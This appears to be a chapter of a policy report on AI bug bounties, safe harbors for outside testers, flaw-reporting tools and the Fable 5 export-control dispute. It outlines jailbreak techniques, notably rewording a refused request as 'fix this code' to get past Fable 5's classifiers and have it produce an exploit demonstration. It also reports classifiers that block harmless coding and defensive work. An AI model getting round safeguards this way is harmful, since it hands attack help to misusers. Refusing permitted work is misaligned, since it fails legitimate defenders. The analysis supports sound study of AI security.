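The July break-in at OpenAI shows what a public bounty can still achieve and why a company might want a more direct arrangement. Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the security company Hacktron describe in *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) how they reported the problem through Bugcrowd on 25 July. OpenAI confirmed a repair about 14 hours later. That is very fast, but Bugcrowd may not be the only reason, because the researchers had also messaged friends at OpenAI directly. A newcomer might not have had such contacts. OpenAI paid the bounty on 1 September.

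The attack began on OpenAI's community forum, which another company, Discourse, hosted, so the researchers had to report Discourse's part separately through HackerOne. OpenAI's rules explicitly excluded the forum, and the company said its award was only for the flaw on its own side. Attackers can ignore that exclusion, so it left a dangerous route untested. But OpenAI can't simply invite the public to attack another company's system.

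On 6 November 2026, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). The July attack had exposed a weakness in this kind of connection. Under a contract, a company can specify which systems testers may attack and get permission from the systems' owners beforehand. It can also pay testers for a careful search that finds nothing, as happens in HackerOne's exercises.

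OpenAI has similar arrangements with other firms besides Hacktron. Four days earlier, it had announced a security exercise in which Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff, using OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had previously hired SpecterOps to continuously red-team its corporate, cloud and production systems.

Under these partnerships, developers again choose some of their testers, much as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in 2022. The public bounty remains open, and it probably helped Hacktron win the contract. But Hacktron was already a professional security company with contacts at OpenAI. The policy researcher who found the legal advice problem at DEF CON, or the testers in Singapore who recognised a slight against a particular caste, would probably not win such a contract or have a high score for software reports.

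A reputation score earned by finding website flaws is also a poor measure of whether someone can spot a dangerous or insulting AI answer. Programs that want people with that skill could reserve a few reports a month for newcomers. Node.js's first rule did roughly that, but the project withdrew it within about five weeks.

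## What protects outside testers, and where can they report?

A company that invites people to test its AI systems also gives them permission. But researchers do plenty of useful testing without an invitation, often to check a developer's claims about a product that millions of people already use. The developer can respond by closing the researcher's account, and in principle it can sue.

### What can happen to someone who tests without permission?

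AI companies' usage policies forbid people to seek certain kinds of answer, and breaking these policies also breaks the terms of service. A jailbreak is therefore a breach even if its purpose is to study the safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney have suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. It repeatedly closed the account of one of the paper's co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, who had helped expose what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and some companies also block their credit cards and email addresses.

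The paper can't show how common this is. Its authors kept most cases anonymous and relied on informal conversations with people who had done such research, which leaves out anyone too worried to start. They also found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Still, other evidence suggests that the risk of losing an account deters researchers. The Hacking Policy Council (2024), a group that lobbies for legal protection for security research, cited a jailbreak study whose authors ran only a small experiment, partly because they feared losing their accounts. Tim Boucher, a tester who lost an account, wrote on a personal blog about being "extremely reluctant" to do similar work again. Many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack without an account.

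Outside testers may also face legal risk under two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bans people from using a computer without authorisation or in ways that exceed their authorisation, and a company could argue that a jailbreak exceeds it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Companies can sue under either law, and some violations are crimes.

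Most of the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite involved conventional security research. Their closest example from generative AI came when the New York Times sued OpenAI, and OpenAI claimed in its defense that the newspaper had hacked its model. On this evidence, an AI tester is much more likely to lose an account than to end up in court.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which covers testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw. That does not obviously include checking whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice than men. HackerOne (2024) warned that the policy might not protect people who test for bias, toxic content or misinformation, and HackerOne (2025) told the White House's science office that the gap remained. Prosecutors may have little interest in charging these testers,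 but a cautious university lawyer will want written assurance.

### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue anyone who researched its systems in good faith and followed its disclosure policy. The company would also treat the research as authorised, waive any terms of service that forbade it, and make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith if somebody else sued. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had closed by mistake.

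Researchers would also have to test only systems within the published scope, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues said the legal protection would depend on what the person had done, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak to criminals would lose it, even if they claimed to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that companies should not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed them to be.

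This works less well for accounts, because a company has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do with the answers. The researchers suggested that universities or nonprofits could vet people in advance and give them access keys that the company could trace, or that suspended users could appeal, ideally to independent reviewers. Vetting avoids interruptions but still favours people with connections. Anyone could use the appeal process, but only after their work had stopped.

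More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbor for AI researchers in March 2024. OpenAI had already read an early draft and extended its own safe harbor to "academic model safety research". *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several other companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The paper asked Congress to protect research on AI platforms by law and to extend a planned Pentagon bounty for AI models from security flaws to unsafe behaviour.

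### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for temporary exemptions from Section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI, including tests for biased or sexually explicit answers. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council supported them. According to Klyman and colleagues, the Justice Department's computer-crime section did too, which suggests that prosecutors did not see this research as a threat.

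The Copyright Office refused the proposed exemption for AI security research on 25 October 2024. One of its officials, Suzy Wilson, said the decision was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that Shira Perlmutter, who headed the office, reasoned that the harm to researchers came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to address it.

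Her reasoning fits the evidence on account bans. Midjourney did not need copyright law to suspend Southen, so an exemption would not have restored the account.

When it refused the exemption, the Copyright Office also clarified that common AI research techniques do not violate Section 1201, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. On that reading, researchers don't need an exemption to use them. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Cohen, wrote in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* that the ruling had reduced the legal risk. However, a court could disagree with the office's interpretation, and the ruling did not address the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

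### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

On 20 January 2026, with the Justice Department's policy unchanged, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of promises that any of its customers could adopt (HackerOne, 2026). It includes most of the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

| Protection | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuit over good-faith testing | Yes | Yes |
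| Relief from terms of service that forbid testing | Yes, for research under the policy | "Limited exemptions" |
| Help if somebody else takes legal action | Yes, by making the researcher's good faith known | Yes, for authorised research |
| Protection against account suspension | Yes, with an appeal | Not mentioned |
| Limits on the company's power to decide what counts as good faith | Yes | Not mentioned |

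An adopting company also agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised. This could help a tester even against prosecutors, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is about unauthorised access. But a company can't authorise everything, since generating certain images is a crime in some places, whatever the reason.

The promises apply only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a travel company adopts the safe harbor for a chatbot built on another developer's model, it can promise not to sue, but the developer could still object to a jailbreak of its model. The travel company would then have to support the tester but could not stop the developer from taking action.

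HackerOne's announcement named no company that had adopted the safe harbor, though it listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, so testers have to check each company separately. CyberScoop also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control over outside research. Neither company responded to its request for comment before publication.

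### What do invited testers give up?

People who join Anthropic's universal jailbreak bounty have clear permission to attack its models, but the non-disclosure agreement they sign is strict. They may say that the program exists and that they took part. They may not reveal information about the models, how the safeguards work or who else took part unless Anthropic consents. They may not publish a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and "without further obligation".

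Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network also worked under non-disclosure agreements.

Anthropic is much more open about ordinary security flaws than about universal jailbreaks, which their finders may never be able to write about. Its policy on ordinary flaws, as CyberScoop quotes it, supports "researchers' right to publicly disclose vulnerabilities they discover" and asks them only to coordinate the timing. Someone who finds a hole in Anthropic's website can therefore expect to write about it eventually.

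Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a published jailbreak might remain useful to attackers for years. Repairs to a model are often incomplete, whereas users of software like curl can install a corrected version before most attackers have studied the flaw.

Klyman and colleagues argued that foreign adversaries will find such flaws anyway, and that "security through obscurity has long been disproven". A well-funded government probably would find them, but the jailbreak bounties are mainly meant to stop amateurs, who benefit most from a jailbreak someone else has developed. The memo's claim that safety testing carries no additional risk is therefore too strong, at least once a tester has a working jailbreak that could leak.

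Secrecy also has drawbacks. PhD students can't publish their findings, and freelancers can't show them to prospective clients. Other developers don't learn that their models may have the same weakness. People outside the company have to rely on its account of its safeguards, and without a publication date the company is under less pressure to fix the problem.

A recent software case offers weak evidence that this pressure matters. The security firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in products built around the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported that all five flaws the firm had made public had fixes, while many that it had reported privately did not. Publicity may have led the companies to fix those five faster, but researchers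 often wait for a fix before they publish, which would produce the same pattern.

A company could keep the prompts and test questions secret and still let testers say when they reported a universal jailbreak, which model it affected and how long the fix took. That information would help an attacker very little. For less catastrophic flaws, the 90-day limit that Longpre and colleagues borrowed from software seems a reasonable default.

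### How can one report reach several companies?

Even a tester who is free to share a flaw may not know where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, including forms run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, government and university security centres, Mozilla's 0DIN and public databases of AI failures. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. They identified five problems and designed a reporting tool, FLARE-AI, to deal with them.

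| Problem | Examples from the existing systems | FLARE-AI's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Testers don't know where to report | Many researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's forms; only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports | A guide to 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Each system accepts and classifies different flaws | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its bounty accepts three | Accepts every kind of flaw and uses widely known categories |
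| Forms ask for too much or too little | One form has 7 fields and another has 53; most don't ask for the exact model version | Six required fields and up to 30 in total, depending on the flaw |
| Recipients rarely pass reports on | The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | Sends one report to all the recipients the tester selects |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only one system's form gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Directs people to the proper authorities and does not accept the report |

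OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened new public bounties since the consultations, so some of these details may have changed.

FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already harmed someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. The tester then chooses the affected products, and the tool suggests which of the companies' policies the flaw may violate and who should receive the report. It produces a file in a standard format that the recipients' software can read. The tester can download the file and deal with it privately, or have FLARE-AI send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. The tool doesn't store the report.

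FLARE-AI could save testers a lot of work. Suppose a tester finds a prompt injection that hijacks AI agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and wants to report it to all three companies and to the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies deal with shared flaws. By the researchers' count, the four separate forms have at least 30 required fields in total, while FLARE-AI has six. The real saving would be smaller, because a recipient that normally requires 13 answers will probably ask for more information.

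The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public notice about flaws that affected several companies' chatbots, is an earlier example of the idea behind FLARE-AI. FLARE-AI would make it easier to alert several companies without writing to each one.

Several organisations have agreed to connect their systems to FLARE-AI, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contributed to its design. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the designers fixed the problems the researchers ran into. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs, and it does not force anyone to respond to a report. It also creates a new risk, because more people can leak an unfixed flaw when dozens of organisations are alerted to it.

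Non-disclosure agreements limit what FLARE-AI can do about the most dangerous jailbreaks. If a tester in Anthropic's bounty program finds a universal jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model, Anthropic's terms forbid the tester from telling the competitor without Anthropic's consent.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. This creates a record of harm that has already happened, but it provides no place to report a flaw found before anyone is hurt, and no protection from a lawsuit for the tester who finds it. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for the EU AI Office or national regulators, although some organisations that receive its reports can forward them.

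### When the tester and the company disagree

A complaint from December 2026 suggests that reported flaws can go unfixed. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site that links to IEEE Spectrum, a researcher working with people from CERT had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, two of which worked on Anthropic's Claude. The researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market debut in November, the researcher retried one and found that the same prompts still worked. The researcher says Anthropic did not answer further reports.

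This account comes only from the researcher, and the retest result has several possible explanations. The original fix may have failed, it may have worked on an older model and been lost when Anthropic released a new one, or it may have made the jailbreak less reliable without stopping it. CERT's 2025 notice describes a jailbreak also called "Inception". If it is the same one, its general method had been public for about a year and a half, so Anthropic had little to gain from secrecy and plenty of time to test for it.

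The researcher got answers from the various models about firebombs, methamphetamine and uranium enrichment. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty now covers only biology, so these findings would not have earned a reward, and the researcher had to rely on Anthropic's willingness to handle an unpaid report.

To settle the matter, someone would need to know which versions of Claude the researcher and Anthropic tested, how many times each tried the prompts, and how often the prompts worked. The panel that Cattell and colleagues propose for disputes between testers and developers could ask both sides for those records.

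## How did one outside report take a model off the market?

In June 2026, a report from outside testers led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 under export controls three days after Anthropic released it. The government had never before used export controls against an AI model, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026).

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, a program for defending important software, and released Fable 5 for everyone else. If Fable 5's safeguard classifiers flag a cybersecurity request as dangerous, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets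 a notice.

### What people knew about Fable 5's safeguards

At launch, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That figure alone gave too favorable an impression. Even under generous assumptions, it is compatible with testers finding one every 330 hours on average. Anthropic also acknowledged that the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress toward a universal jailbreak, as Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reports. According to CNAS, Fable 5's model card disclosed that the institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

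Public claims of a bypass followed almost at once. The best known came from a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, and the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated it without giving evidence in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed the claim, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published answers and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company added that the classifiers are separate from the model, so persuading the model not to refuse does not switch them off.

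Mozilla's 0DIN had meanwhile tried its whole catalogue of jailbreaks on Fable 5. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. That is a large improvement, but 0DIN passes the jailbreaks it buys to developers, so Anthropic may have trained its newer models against some of them. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or say what kinds of answer the 11 jailbreaks produced. Hall also blames Pliny's jailbreak for the government's order, whereas Anthropic and most news reports trace it to Amazon.

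### The order of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. They reportedly told Anthropic first (ITPro, *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the finding with the White House. It remained unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards and when it had first contacted Anthropic (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*).

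At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's noncitizen employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone that night.

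The order's legal basis was a rule that lets the Commerce Department notify a single company that it needs a licence. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

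The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the model's withdrawal. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports his account that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* quotes Sacks as saying that the government then acted "reluctantly" and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court".

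In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, because all safeguards have narrow jailbreaks. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

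Neither this statement nor Anthropic's longer account of 30 June mentions a request to fix or withdraw the model. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had seen a demonstration and read what it believed was the underlying report, so it could at least have started on a fix, which would have been difficult from a description alone.

The dispute also had a political side. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the order, according to CyberScoop. An order with no published evidence was therefore unlikely to persuade people who distrusted the administration, though none of this shows that the concern was insincere.

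### Was it a jailbreak at all?

Before the order, Anthropic privately asked Katie Moussouris to assess Amazon's report. Moussouris created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon, helped write the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

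Moussouris describes the report in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". They then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, in which people find a bug, fix it and check the fix, and "not a guardrail bypass".

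Attackers can use the same process. Kahn points out that a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, and a script that checks a repair may show how to trigger the original flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic described the technique as involving only "routine defensive cybersecurity work". But the company later listed exploit development among the activities its classifiers should block, so by that standard the safeguards seem to have failed at least once.

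Despite that failure, an attacker would have gained nothing from Fable 5 in these particular cases, because other models could do the same work. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit.

That evidence is good but limited, because known and planted vulnerabilities may be much easier to find than the ones a serious attacker wants. Anthropic's published results do not rule out that the same request would have led Fable 5 to harder vulnerabilities that weaker models miss. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi proposed testing this on unpatched code in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers who did not know where the flaw was would attack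 the code, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the technique gave attackers nothing extra.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their main argument was that other models could do similar work. They were well placed to judge that, but not Amazon's report, which Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert to have read. Her involvement may have hurt Anthropic's case. Kahn reports that Axios cited an unnamed source who said the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat".

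An earlier case makes the US government's response look inconsistent. In April 2026 the UK institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS, but the US government did not impose export controls on that model. The comparison isn't exact, because the institute was a government tester and GPT-5.5 was less capable at hacking than Mythos. Still, a universal jailbreak is normally far more serious than one that helps with a single kind of task.

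### What the fix cost

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and worked with the government and Amazon on the review. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

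Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only one technique, so it is a poor guide to how the classifier would handle a new one. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did rate the old safeguards that highly, the government had restricted a model that its own specialists considered well protected.

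Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only answers that Anthropic would have been happy to give anyway. The company had already made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch. Expert Insights reports that at release Anthropic expected fewer than 5% of sessions to fall back to Opus 4.8.

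Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It gave no figure for the increase, although it had published refusal rates for its earlier jailbreak classifiers. Without that figure, outsiders can't weigh the benefit of the fix against the work it interrupts.

Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that this was "exactly what happened", because defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging. She also expected other American developers to make their safeguards stricter to avoid a similar order. She argued that most organisations would never qualify for Mythos 5, so they would have to defend themselves with a model that kept passing their requests to a weaker one. Fable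 5's classifiers also aim to block professional penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users, which restricts the people most likely to report flaws in other companies' software.

On Anthropic's own evidence, the new classifier brought little benefit. When it blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The classifier protects people only if Amazon's technique could also have drawn abilities out of Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 lacks.

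### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide how serious the finding was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic outlined a severity scale it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Within days, Anthropic followed with a more detailed draft that defines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with five levels. They run from CJS-0, for findings that are only informational, up to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

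Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What reviewers ask | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Other widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work for? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
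| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted tester keeps it secret | Already public, or very easy to find |

They add the four scores to get a provisional level. Because the levels are roughly exponential, adding scores works somewhat like multiplying risks. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, they rate it CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. A zero on any other axis only lowers the total.

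Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed one exceptionally dangerous vulnerability, if the developer could not fix it soon, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with other known flaws. The rule stops a company from explaining away an embarrassing score, but the company can still be lenient when it scores the four axes, which involves most of the judgement.

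Anthropic's examples at the top of the scale include a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A harmless database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

The draft's most useful example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability in Log4j that became public in December 2021. Log4j is a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs, and the vulnerability let attackers run commands on other people's servers. Suppose a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell.

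- **In December 2021**, the draft assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain is high. If the technique worked only on this one vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, which might make the total misleadingly low. Reviewers could then raise the level, because Log4Shell was a new, hard-to-find and critical flaw in widely used software.
- **Today**, every scanner detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops at CJS-0, even if anyone can find the jailbreak online and use it on the first try.

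The model does the same thing both times. Only the tools available to everybody else have changed.

If reviewers accepted Anthropic's tests, Amazon's technique would probably also score zero for capability gain and end up as CJS-0, although it was easy to use and discover. If the technique also worked on vulnerabilities that other models could not find, it could score much higher. The scale alone would therefore not have settled the argument in June, but both sides could have used it to see that they needed to test the technique on such vulnerabilities.

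Measuring jailbreaks against other available tools is sensible, because blocking an answer in Fable 5 achieves little if anyone can get it from Kimi K2.7. But it also means that one careless developer can lower everyone's severity scores. If a company released a model as capable as Mythos with no safeguards, jailbreaks of Fable 5 would be rated less severe, even though the world would have become more dangerous.

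A jailbreak scores lower on the discoverability axis if the person who found it keeps it secret, and higher once it is public. That reflects the immediate risk, but it would be a bad basis for rewards because testers who acted more responsibly would get lower scores.

### How does it compare with software scores?

Anthropic cited CVSS, the formula for scoring software flaws, as a model for CJS, but the two scales measure different things. A CVSS base score describes the flaw itself, while a CJS score describes what the jailbreak adds for an attacker on the day of the assessment. The 7.5 for curl's memory overflow therefore does not change as hacking tools improve. CJS suits jailbreaks better, because CVSS would usually score them at zero, but somebody has to keep testing rival tools to know what a jailbreak adds.

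Security teams have learned not to rely too heavily on CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites research finding that choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. It also notes that CISA has moved federal agencies to a method that considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw. The article warns that Anthropic's axes similarly leave out what the jailbroken model can reach. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than the same jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

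CNAS partly fills this gap in a separate proposal, published while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of its four axes resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how far the method has spread. The fourth, "depth", is whether the jailbreak works in one exchange, a longer conversation or an extended agent task.

The bigger difference is who scores the jailbreaks. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry before the government chooses a response. In June, Anthropic itself ran the comparison with weaker models that it cited publicly. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. The article's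 author is a founding member of OWASP's own project to score AI vulnerabilities, so the recommendation is not neutral, but companies that score their own models do have a conflict of interest.

### Where testers can send cyber jailbreaks now

Alongside the draft scale, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also promised that a team would watch the main reporting channels around the clock and start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Anthropic would tell the government about significant jailbreaks itself, so officials should no longer have to learn about one from another company's chief executive.

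Anthropic's older jailbreak bounty requires participants to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and it pays for results. The announcements of the new program mention none of these, so unless its detailed terms say otherwise, it is closer to a disclosure policy than to a bounty. That suits a finding like Amazon's, which was far too narrow to earn a reward for a universal jailbreak but still needed a quick assessment.

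Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism, but set no date for a final version. It is unclear what has happened to the scale or the program since July, including whether other developers or the government use the scores and how many reports the program has received. The program and the scale are still needed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes a universal jailbreak that got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to assist with cyberattacks.

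Anthropic has also released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have stronger cyber abilities than any of its earlier models. A technique that gave attackers nothing new on Fable 5 could help them much more on a successor, so an old CJS-0 rating would not be a safe reason to ignore it.

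## Do these programs make AI systems safer?

Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 led Anthropic to add a classifier, but nobody has shown that the classifier stopped an attack. Similar evidence is missing for most AI bounties and contests. Saying that such a program "works" could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Claim | Study that would test it | Evidence for AI programs |
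|---|---|---|
| The program finds flaws | One failure that other people can reproduce | Thousands of examples |
| It finds flaws that other testing misses | Staff and outsiders test the same version separately, and someone compares their findings | Case studies, but apparently no matched comparison |
| The company fixes the flaws | New attackers test the system before and after the repair | A few retests, mostly by the companies themselves |
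| Less harm occurs | Researchers compare incidents in similar products with and without a program | Apparently none |

Software researchers have studied bug bounties for more than a decade, and their work is the best available guide to claims AI researchers have barely tested.

### What software bounties cost

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome's program had paid about $580,000 for 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's had paid about $570,000 for 190, or roughly $3,000 each. The programs accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

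According to Network Computing, the researchers compared the cost of the bounties with that of employing a developer for $150,000 a year, made up of a $100,000 salary and 50% in overheads. The developer would have had to find about 130 vulnerabilities a year to match Chrome's cost per bounty, or 50 to match Firefox's. Few people could do that, so the bounties looked like good value.

Walshe and Simpson reached a similar conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, using data they collected in late 2018 and early 2019. The average HackerOne program in their sample cost about $84,000 a year, more than hiring one London software engineer (about $65,000 in the first year) but less than hiring two. An organization running such a program could expect 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical.

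Sridhar and Ng (2021) point out in *Hacking for good* that the $84,000 excludes the platform's subscription fee, the cost of managing the program and the time staff spend sorting reports. They add that public programs attract 3.5 times as many testers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. A bounty also pays only for the report, not for the repairs a hired engineer could make.

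### Early finds and few finders

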